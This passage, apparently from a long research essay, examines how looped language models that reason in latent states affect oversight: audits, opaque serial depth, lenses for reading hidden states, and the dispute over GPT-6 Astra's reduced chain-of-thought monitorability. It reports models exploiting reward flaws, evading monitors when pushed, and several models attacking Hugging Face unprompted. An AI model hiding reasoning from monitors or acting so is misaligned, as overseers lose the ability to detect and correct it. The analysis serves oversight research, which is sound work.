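Agreement between runs would be very strong evidence if their mistakes were independent. If each of ten runs had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, all ten would be wrong about once in ten million problems. But the runs share the same weights, so a wrong rule can make them all fail together. Relatedly, Huang and colleagues note that extra starting states can help when a correct resting state exists but is hard to reach or competes with wrong ones, but not when no correct resting state exists.

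Disagreement between runs is easier to interpret than agreement. If a problem has only one right answer and two runs give different answers, at least one is wrong. An overseer can use disagreement to reject answers, but needs some other reason to accept answers on which all runs agree.

### Checking the answer directly

Anyone can check a completed Sudoku without a label by confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit once and that the original clues are unchanged.

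A reliable check also solves the problem of when to stop iterating. The overseer can test the answer after every iteration and keep the first one that passes, so overthinking does no harm. Accuracy at the best iteration then becomes a realistic measure of performance, though normally that iteration can't be identified without an answer key.

How much we can verify depends on what the model provides. If a model traces a path between two points, the path proves that they are connected. A "no" proves nothing by itself, but the model could support it by listing every point reachable from the first. Anyone could then confirm that the second point is missing from the list and that no link leads out of it. It is harder to support a claim that a solution is the best possible. We can easily check that a round trip visits each of thirty cities, but nobody knows a quick general way to confirm that it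 is the shortest.

In formal mathematics, computers can check answers to very hard problems directly. In a proof assistant such as Lean, each step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel rejects the proof if any step fails. People don't have to understand the proof or know how the model found it, so the check works whether the model reasoned in readable text or in a latent state. In 2026, AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and computers checked the proofs, which no human labeller could have supplied as training labels.

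The kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches what people intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that a program keeps passwords secret and writes the formal statement "no password reaches a log file". A program that sends passwords by email could satisfy that statement, and the proof would be valid.

Where reliable checks exist, developers have less need for easy labels because they can train the model directly on hard problems and reward answers that pass. Easy labels matter most for the research judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues, which no program can check. An evaluator trained on easy cases might help, but its judgement would also have to generalise to hard ones. The proposal would therefore be most useful on the problems where its answers are hardest to confirm.

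### Paying for an audit

An overseer may be able to buy correct labels for some harder problems. Suppose a model has trained on problems of up to eight steps. The overseer picks 300 problems at random from the next tier, which has nine to twelve steps, and pays specialists to solve them. The model runs for a number of iterations fixed in advance and gets all 300 right. How high could its error rate on that tier still be?

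If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is therefore about 1%. A model with a higher error rate would pass this audit less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of problems gives almost the same bound. A bound of 0.1% would require about 3,000 labels. A single error among the 300 problems would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

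The bound also assumes that the overseer tests only one model. A model that is wrong 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing. If a developer tries twenty such models with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. Using the audit problems to choose the number of iterations weakens the bound in a similar way.

Even a perfectly conducted audit puts no limit on the error rate for problems of thirteen or more steps. In the earlier parity example, with each 1 counted as a step, a counter that resets to 0 at 13 would pass this audit, as would the correct rule, but it would get every string with thirteen to twenty-five 1s wrong. The error rate on the next tier could still be anything from 0% to 100%, and a million more labels from the audited tier would not narrow that range.

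Real models can fail this suddenly. Chen's path network was perfectly accurate at eight links but no better than chance at ten, so an audit at eight links would have found no errors.

The audit provides no evidence that every step has the same small, independent chance of failing, and this would have been false for Chen's network. If the overseer assumed it anyway, they could extrapolate from an error rate of 1% at twelve steps to about 2% at twenty-four.

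An audit can also test signals such as agreement between runs from different starting states, but only if the model makes some mistakes. Suppose the overseer buys 300 labels from a still harder tier and finds 52 wrong answers. The runs agree on 240 problems, of which 12 are wrong, and disagree on the other 60, of which 40 are wrong. Accepting only the answers on which the runs agree would cut the error rate from 17% to 5%. This result, too, applies only to the tested tier. On harder problems, mistakes might come less from diverging states and more from a wrong rule that every run follows. Each new tier needs its own labels, and eventually the problems become too hard for any specialist to solve.

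## Measuring how much reasoning leaves no readable text

If a model writes down its reasoning, people may be able to check that reasoning even when they can't check the answer directly. Suppose a model tracks a ball under one of five cups through forty swaps and answers "cup 4". If it wrote down the ball's position after every ten swaps, an overseer could check each stretch separately and find any mistake. If it tracked all forty swaps inside its recurrent loop before writing anything, the overseer would have to redo the whole task.

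Written reasoning can also reveal what a model is trying to do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that when models exploited flaws in their training rewards or manipulated data, they often wrote about it openly, in phrases such as "Let's hack". Monitorability is how well an overseer can identify relevant facts about a model's behaviour, here mainly by reading its chain of thought.

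### Why hard tasks make ordinary transformers write

Korbak and colleagues argue that an ordinary transformer has to write down some of its reasoning if a task is hard enough:

1. The most serious harms, such as a model sabotaging research or secretly copying its own weights, probably require long planning.
2. Long planning takes many steps in sequence, and later steps need the results of earlier ones.
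3. While an ordinary transformer produces a token, results move only from earlier layers to later ones. They can get back to the early layers only through the text the model writes.
4. A long enough chain of steps therefore has to pass through the text.
5. Models learn from human writing, so by default they use words in ways people understand.

The third premise fails in a looped model, because the last layer of the repeated block passes its state directly back to the first. Results can therefore return to the early layers without becoming text. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* proves that a looped model can simulate T steps of chain of thought with T loops. The fifth premise still holds for whatever the model writes, but it doesn't cover steps that never appear in the text.

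The argument has limits even for ordinary transformers. A model could write down only the harmless part of its reasoning, and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

A model may also write out its reasoning when it doesn't need to. Huginn and the Thinking versions of Ouro both do so on maths problems, although they have loops. An overseer can learn a lot from this habit, but can rely on it less than if the model had to write its reasoning out. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects models to lose the habit more easily if they can reason at length without text. Developers routinely train models in ways that discourage visibly bad reasoning, and a looped model can do that reasoning in its loops instead.

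### Opaque serial depth

How much a model can work out before it has to write something depends on its architecture. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. The paper treats everything between the prompt and the final answer as one large circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. It marks the points that people can read, normally the prompt and every written token. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit that passes no readable point on the way.

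Only steps that must happen one after another count toward depth. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair. The definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same result, so an inefficient program doesn't inflate a model's measured depth.

Counting layers instead of operations is enough for a simple comparison. The table shows a model with 32 layers.

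| How the model runs | Layers applied in sequence | Longest stretch without readable text |
|---|---|---|
| Once, then writes a token | 32 | 32 |
| Two loops, then writes a token | 64 | 64 |
| 32 loops, then writes a token | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Once for each of 32 tokens | 1,024 | 32 |

The last two rows contain the same amount of sequential computation. The chain of thought in the last row divides it into 32 short stretches with a readable token after each, while the 32 loops run as a single stretch with no readable tokens in between.

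For real models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on Google's Gemma 3 family, which has no loops. The bounds are 4,490 operations for the version with 1 billion weights, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. These are for the longest text each model can handle, but length matters little. For the largest model the formula is

11,322 + 20 × log₂(number of tokens)

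so doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations.

The results are upper bounds because finding the shallowest possible circuit is usually too difficult. They limit how much sequential reasoning a model could do without leaving readable text, but they don't measure how much it does. For example, if a loop reaches its fixed point after five iterations, running it for 32 increases the layer count but adds no new reasoning.

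Reasoning that leaves no readable text can run deeper than the number of loops per token. To save memory, Zhu and colleagues tested a version of Ouro that, while writing, kept only the fourth loop's attention data for earlier tokens. Accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed, at 78.85% compared with 78.92%. But the first loop for each new token could then use what the fourth loop had computed for earlier tokens. Each new token would add about three loops to the chain of computation that bypasses the text. After a thousand tokens, the chain would be about 3,000 loops long, even with at most four loops per token.

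The measurement also depends on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests. One is whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning using only the information at that point. The other is whether training pushed that information to resemble human writing or to look good to people, without strong pressure towards anything else. They accept that both tests involve judgement. A readable point also shows only one moment in the reasoning, and may not explain how the model got there.

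### A version that developers can apply before training

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from Redwood Research, replace these tests with a more specific rule. A point in the computation counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

- Pretraining taught the model to produce something people understand there, such as text, code or images.
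- The model can produce only tokens whose meanings come from that pretraining (a few markers with obvious meanings, such as the end of a text, are also allowed).
- Nobody has altered the model, or trained it, to use those tokens as a code for another kind of data.

A model fails the second condition if it feeds its latent vectors back to itself as "thoughts", and the third if it is trained to encode its latent state in English-looking text and then decode it.

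A developer can check all three conditions from the architecture, the training plan and the way the model will run, so the score is available before training. Measuring monitorability directly requires a trained model, and researchers would have to agree on which tasks to use and how hard to try to elicit the model's capabilities.

For an ordinary transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

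depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context length⌉ + 17)

The width is the number of values in the state at each token, the context length is the number of tokens the model can take in, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a looped model, the depth of one loop is multiplied by the number of loops. If the 32-layer model has a width of 4,096 and a context of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 48 + 17 + 17 = 82. The depth is 2,624 for one pass, 5,248 for two loops and 83,968 for 32. (These figures are not comparable with the Gemma bounds, because the two papers allow different basic operations.)

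According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. The 32-layer model would stay well below that level with two loops but exceed it with seven. Sheffield and colleagues equate a doubling of depth with years of progress, because depth has grown so slowly in ordinary models. They suggest that companies with secret architectures should report depth as a multiple of a known model's. OpenAI has described GPT-6 Astra in similar terms, saying its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

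Because the score can be determined in advance, it misses some ways that reasoning can become hard to read. If reinforcement learning turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the text still counts as readable and the depth stays the same. The measure also gives low scores to some models that write by repeatedly revising a whole passage at once, although Redwood Research expects their drafts to be harder to follow than a normal chain of thought. Nor does the score change when models that already loop deeply switch from communicating with each other in text to exchanging latent states. The measure can also overstate the danger. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high because of long sequences of operations that each take very little compute, which Sheffield and colleagues consider a flaw in their definition.

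Redwood Research considered requiring the chain of thought to stay legible, but this would give developers a reason to train models to write tidy text that might no longer reflect the actual reasoning. It also considered testing what models can do without writing anything. This is closer to the real concern, but the results depend on how well the testers draw out a model's abilities, and the results can't be known before training.

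### Attempts to read latent states

Depth would matter less if people could read the latent states. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, using Huginn and sums such as (9 + 8) × 2. They told the model to give only the answer, so that any working had to happen in its latent state, and ran it for 16 iterations. After each layer, they converted the state into a ranking of possible next tokens in two ways. The logit lens applies only the model's last step, which turns vectors into token scores. The coda lens first runs the state through the two layers that normally follow the loop.

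The two lenses often gave completely different readings of the same state. After the last layer of the repeated block, the coda lens produced digits, while the logit lens produced unrelated words such as "friendships" and "impulse". After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer".

To look for intermediate steps, Lu and colleagues selected 67 sums that Huginn had answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. In 2 × 3 + 1, a model that worked step by step should favour 6 first and 7 later. Instead, the intermediate and final results both rose quickly in the ranking during the early iterations. The two did swap places around the sixth iteration in most examples, but the researchers left this for later work to explain.

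They found little evidence of a latent chain of thought, but thought one might exist in a form too subtle or spread out for their tools to detect. There may also have been little reasoning to find, since Huginn answered only 19% of the sums correctly. Without written working, it never reached 5% on GSM8K, even with 256 iterations.

In a five-week project, von Busch (2026) repeated the lens experiments on Huginn with arithmetic and logic problems. The decoded answers sometimes changed from wrong to right as the model iterated, which von Busch took as a sign that latent reasoning may be easier to interpret than people had feared. The findings are preliminary, based on qualitative analysis, and concern the model's draft answers rather than its reasoning steps. Readings of 9, 9 and then 7, for example, would show an overseer when the model changed its answer but not why.

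Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, recovered more. Their lens measures how small changes to the state at one layer affect a later layer, averaged over many texts, and uses the result to translate states into words. When they gave Ouro a prompt about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, they could read "Italy" from its latent state, although the word never appeared in the prompt. They could also change the model's answers in predictable ways by changing states along the directions that the lens identified, so the lens was finding information that the model used.

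This worked only with the right lens. A lens aimed at Ouro's final layer showed only punctuation throughout the first three loops, but separate lenses fitted for the end of each loop showed the missing concepts from the second loop onwards. In Huginn, a lens worked across only about two iterations. An overseer who finds nothing in a latent state therefore can't conclude that nothing is there, and the same caution applies to Lu and colleagues' negative results.

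The repetition in loops should make them easier to study. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that each loop repeats the stages of processing that an ordinary model goes through once. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* found that attention heads, the parts of a layer that collect information from other tokens, kept the same roles at every iteration in all eight models it examined. Researchers who understand one pass through the block may therefore understand much of the next. However, preliminary evidence suggests that in unstable models the stages drift when the model runs past its training depth. A lens tested at the training depth might fail in the longer runs that the supervision proposal needs.

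Even a good lens gives the overseer only words, without the reasoning that connects them. If the words are "Italy" followed by "euro", the overseer can easily guess what the model did. But if they are "audit" and "delay", the model might be planning either to finish an audit on time or to obstruct it.

### Ouro's answers after each loop

Zhu and colleagues claim that Ouro's latent reasoning is more faithful than a written chain of thought. They call reasoning faithful if it follows a correct procedure and causes the answer, so that changing an intermediate state would change the answer. Written reasoning is unfaithful when the answer is already fixed and the model writes a justification for it. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning, a simple classifier could predict the final answer almost perfectly from the model's internal signals, which suggested that the written reasoning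 had almost no effect on the answer.

Zhu and colleagues tested Ouro on 1,000 pairs of questions from Quora, many of them ambiguous. The model had to decide whether the two questions in each pair meant the same thing, and the researchers read out its answer after every loop. The answers after the second and third loops matched on 551 pairs, and those after the second and fourth matched on only 361. A classifier given the model's state at the end of one loop could not reliably predict the answer after the next. The researchers concluded that each loop contributes to the computation and can revise an earlier answer.

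Answers that change between loops are weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model that guessed at random for three loops and decided in the fourth would also change its answer. Zhu and colleagues call their test an observational proxy because they did not alter the latent states to see whether the answer changed. Wang and Reid did alter Ouro's states, and found that they had to repeat a change in every remaining loop because each loop tended to rebuild the original content. So the third loop does not simply start from whatever someone reads after the second.

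Zhu and colleagues are right that latent states help produce the answer, while a written justification may not. But the internal states of any neural network do this, and an overseer also needs to know what the states mean.

The same paper describes Ouro's intermediate predictions as closely aligned with its final ones, and proposes screening the early predictions for harmful content before the user sees any text. On the Quora questions, such a screen would predict the final answer less accurately than random guessing. The second loop agreed with the final answer on 36% of pairs, and because there are only two possible answers, it gave the opposite answer on the other 64%.

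The two claims can both be true because most tokens are much easier to predict than a difficult yes or no. In Ouro, as in most of the looped models mentioned earlier, most tokens in a response are final after one iteration. A screen could therefore match most of the words in a response and still miss the decision that matters. *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (Luo and Yu, 2026) shows that, in both Huginn and Ouro, the scores behind an answer can keep changing even where the early answer matches the final one.

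### Equal depth with and without a loop

A looped model doesn't necessarily do more hidden computation than an ordinary one. As the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out, reused layers add hidden computation just as separate layers do. Running 22 layers twice gives the same depth as running 44 layers once, and making an ordinary model bigger can have a similar effect. This holds under both definitions of opaque serial depth. It also fits the finding in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that, on many reasoning tasks, a looped model can match or beat an ordinary model of equal total depth.

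At equal depth, a looped model might even be easier to read than an ordinary one, which is trained to predict the next token only after its last layer. Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro to make that prediction at the end of every loop. Wang and Reid found that the early predictions matched the final one in up to 92% of cases.

But anyone running a looped model can double its depth by doubling the number of loops, whereas doubling the depth of an ordinary model normally requires training a new one. With a context of 65,536 tokens, Redwood's formula gives the larger Ouro model a depth of about 14,800 at the four loops it was trained with. At eight loops, the depth is about 29,600, far above that of any open model that reasons in text.

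So far, increasing the number of loops after training has rarely made language models more accurate, and it made the larger Ouro model much worse. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* also predicts that processing the same token further will stop helping beyond some number of loops. Developers can still train models with more loops from the start.

If supervising hard reasoning with easy labels worked as proposed, this practical limit would disappear. The model would run longest on the hardest problems, so its opaque serial depth would be greatest where people have no labels and most need to see the reasoning.

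One compromise is to have the model output text at regular intervals. If the 32-layer model produced text after every two loops, a 32-loop run would have at most 64 layers between readable points instead of 1,024. Korbak and colleagues suggest studying hybrids that combine latent reasoning with some visible text. The 64-layer limit would hold only if the latent state were reset after each piece of text. If the state carried over, information could bypass the text, and the longest opaque path would again be 1,024 layers.

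## GPT-6 Astra and the dispute over hidden reasoning

The trade-off between looping and readable text became a practical issue in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a leading commercial model that reportedly uses recurrent depth. OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers disagreed about whether looping contributed to this and what other developers would do next.

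### The report and OpenAI's reply

Amir Efrati of the news site The Information broke the story in the week of the release, citing a person with knowledge of Astra's development. *Astra is hard to monitor* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main passages. Efrati reported that the technique improved Astra's answers by processing the same text several times, but also meant that less of the model's thinking would be visible. He wrote that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself, but that people inside OpenAI and elsewhere were concerned that developers might take the technique much further.

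Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. This amounts to confirming that Astra loops to some extent, although Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, would neither confirm nor deny the report. On 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still called Astra "reportedly" a looped transformer.

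Some coverage overstated the change. Kahn wrote that a looped transformer produces no natural language except its final answer. But Huginn and Ouro are looped models that also write out their reasoning, and OpenAI examined Astra's written chains of thought at length in its tests.

Pachocki's figure limits how much hidden computation can happen in sequence, but it also leaves open how much of that comes from a loop. Suppose GPT-4 had 100 layers (its technical report gave no details of the architecture). Astra's depth could then be as high as 200. It could reach that depth with 200 separate layers, with 80 layers if 40 of them ran four times, or with 24 layers if 22 of them ran nine times.

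It also doesn't show how Astra's depth compares with that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol's depth is also within a factor of two of GPT-4's, Astra could be anywhere from a quarter as deep as Sol to four times as deep.

Pachocki promised more details later. His statement left out which layers repeat, how many times, whether the number varies with the problem, and whether OpenAI could raise it after training. It also didn't define the depth of the computation graph. A depth figure for a single token would leave out any hidden computation that carries over to the next token, as it can in one version of Ouro.

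### Monitoring under ordinary conditions

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the fall in monitorability among the most important facts about the launch but does not mention recurrent depth. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the details.

In each test, Astra did a task, and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. For example, the researchers added a hint to a problem and asked the monitor whether the hint had influenced Astra's answer. In other tests, the monitor had to say which steps Astra had taken or whether Astra had cheated on a coding task. The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

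| What the monitor could see | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long chains |
| Actions and final outputs only | Higher |
| Both | Lower at most lengths |

OpenAI plots these scores against length and gives no single figure for the fall. It attributes most of the gap in the first row to Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also left its chain of thought empty or nearly empty more often than Sol did. When OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, the gap largely closed on three tests but remained on two others. In those two, the researchers' change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but the reason in its chain of thought looked independent of the change.

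Only the first pattern suggests more hidden computation. A model that can do more in a single pass needs to write out less of its reasoning, whether or not the pass contains a loop. The second pattern is unfaithful reasoning, which researchers had already found in models without loops.

OpenAI regards only part of the higher score in the second row as a real improvement. On two tests, Astra's final answers acknowledged the researchers' change more often. On two others, the difference came mainly from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

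When OpenAI pushed the models to evade monitoring, Astra succeeded more often than Sol. But OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could conceal reasoning that a task required it to write down.

OpenAI released Astra because its alignment tests found the model more likely than Sol to respect safety and security restrictions. Mowshowitz objects that some of this evidence comes from reading Astra's chain of thought, and that this evidence deserves less confidence if the chain of thought now reveals less of the model's reasoning.

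### Solving problems without writing

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra independently, and the system card includes its results. In one test, the models had to solve maths competition problems without any written reasoning. The result is a time horizon, roughly how long people need for problems that the model gets right half the time.

The table also covers controllability, which is how often a model obeys instructions about its chain of thought, such as "use only lowercase letters". High controllability makes a chain of thought less trustworthy, because a model that can control the text might also use it to mislead. OpenAI's figures are for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

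| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon without written reasoning (the Institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Controllability (the Institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Controllability (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The time horizon grew almost ninefold between the two models. Mowshowitz would have expected a horizon of five to nine minutes given Astra's general ability, and calls the unexplained remainder "dark matter".

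The Institute warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the result. It also had little time to test Astra, and it makes no claim about the model's overall monitorability. OpenAI's tests likewise found that Astra could do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. Outsiders can't easily check this, because OpenAI has no plans to release the mode that switches reasoning off.

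The time horizon doesn't measure depth. A person might spend most of half an hour looking for an approach that a model recognises at once, so a model can improve on this test without performing more sequential steps. A model can also have great depth and gain little from it, as Huginn did when it answered word problems without writing out its working.

The Institute also found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than Sol's and contained more unclear phrases, but people could generally follow it.

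### Causes of the decline

Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, names three:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line between the outputs they train and the reasoning they try to leave alone.
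- Models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes models more capable without any written reasoning.

In the system card, OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause the rise in controllability. One reason to believe this is that controllability increased during Astra's reinforcement learning. Developers choose a model's architecture before this stage, so the loop alone can't explain that increase. But a looped model might respond differently to the same training. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented low controllability as a safeguard, and Mowshowitz notes that the research behind it found that reinforcement learning lowered controllability.

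The system card's denial covers only controllability. The card makes no similar claim about what a model can do without written reasoning, which extra depth should affect more directly. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, went further and said that he and his colleagues attributed the whole fall in monitorability to greater intelligence, not to architecture. But OpenAI also found that controllability rises with a model's ability without written reasoning, so if the loop increased that ability, it might have affected controllability indirectly.

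OpenAI returned to these causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026), which Pachocki co-wrote. The study uses the same two measures as proxies for monitorability and examines four influences on them.

| Influence | Effect that OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Lower perplexity improves reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Architecture | Some changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought |
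| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability |
| Training data written by models | Can increase controllability |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. At a perplexity of eight, it is as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers work to lower perplexity because doing so makes models better at almost everything. On this evidence, ordinary progress in pretraining also reduces how much a model needs to write. OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

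The study is compatible with Pachocki's September claim but makes it less reassuring. Monitoring can get harder with no change in architecture, and some changes in architecture can make it harder still. draganover reaches a similar conclusion and asks all leading developers to publish, as OpenAI has done, how their models' perplexity relates to their time horizons without written reasoning.

The AI Security Institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the Institute had anticipated.

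None of this shows how much the loop contributed to the change from Sol to Astra, because OpenAI also changed the pretraining data and the grading used in reinforcement learning. A controlled experiment would train two versions of one model, one with the loop and one without, on the same data and with the same reinforcement learning. Researchers could then compare time horizons, controllability and monitoring scores. They would need to do this both at equal depth and at equal training compute, because the loop might matter only through the depth it adds.

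### Low depth and the next model

Much of the criticism was about what might follow Astra. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that its reported design might be the worst development for AI safety so far. He accepted that the hidden reasoning seemed limited, but he worried most that developers would increase it until models reasoned almost entirely in latent states. His colleague Buck Shlegeris pointed out that OpenAI could increase the recurrence massively.

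Published looped language models have rarely improved when run past their training depth, so OpenAI would probably have to train its next model with more loops instead. Outsiders might not be able to tell whether it had done so.

Greenblatt had a practical reason for concern. In July 2026, several OpenAI models had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, and the independent investigation he worked on relied heavily on the models' chains of thought. Peter Wildeford, policy director at the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, shared Greenblatt's concern. He told Kahn that OpenAI's use of recurrent depth was "potentially reckless" and that moving away from readable reasoning would be the wrong direction.

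Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low. But he warned that other companies might use more depth even if OpenAI did not, and urged Pachocki to help create an industry standard with precise technical specifications. Mowshowitz gives the economic reason for such a standard: each company will be tempted to increase depth if it makes models better.

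Others were not very worried about the design. Sebastian Raschka's point about equal depth implies that a shallow loop is a minor change. A researcher who posts as xuan argued similarly, but said that about a hundred passes' worth of computation before each token would be more worrying. Thomas Larsen, also of the AI Futures Project, was alarmed by the first report, but after Pachocki's reply he called the increase in opaque serial depth minor. He still wanted companies to go no further until they had much better tools for alignment and interpretability.

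With the depth as low as Pachocki says, these two groups disagree less about Astra than about whether developers will keep the depth that low. The main safeguard OpenAI has offered is a promise in the system card not to accept further losses of monitorability beyond an unspecified "limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment generalises.

It is also unclear how low a limit on depth would have to be. Sol and Astra may both be within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth, yet the measured time horizon without written reasoning grew almost ninefold from Sol to Astra. As pretraining improves, models can do more within the same depth, so a limit that is strict enough today may permit dangerous reasoning later. A standard could combine a depth limit with regular tests of what a model can do without written reasoning. The tests would catch improvements that don't increase depth, and a model's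 depth would be harder to dispute than its test results.

Outsiders would also need a way to check such figures. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Pachocki helped write *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), which asked developers to report on monitorability. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and Kokotajlo were also co-authors. The policy analyst Dean Ball argued that independent experts should examine such design decisions under a legal mandate and report what they find. Pachocki has also called for mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

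Achiam doubted that readable reasoning was worth defending as a principle. He considered it too fragile to support long-term safety and thought efforts to make models understandable should go well beyond it. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that even if a useful tool will eventually fail, that is no reason to break it before anyone has a replacement.

### Astra and easy labels

No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained Astra to solve hard problems from easy labelled examples, or that Astra loops more often on harder problems. Its benchmark scores are therefore not evidence for or against the supervision proposal.

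OpenAI defends Astra's design by pointing to its low depth. This creates a difficulty for the proposal, which needs depth to increase with the difficulty of the problem. Between one token and the next, a model limited to twice GPT-4's depth could not run anywhere near the thousands of iterations that some maze networks ran. A developer who accepted that limit would have to do the long computation in readable text, as ordinary reasoning models already do.
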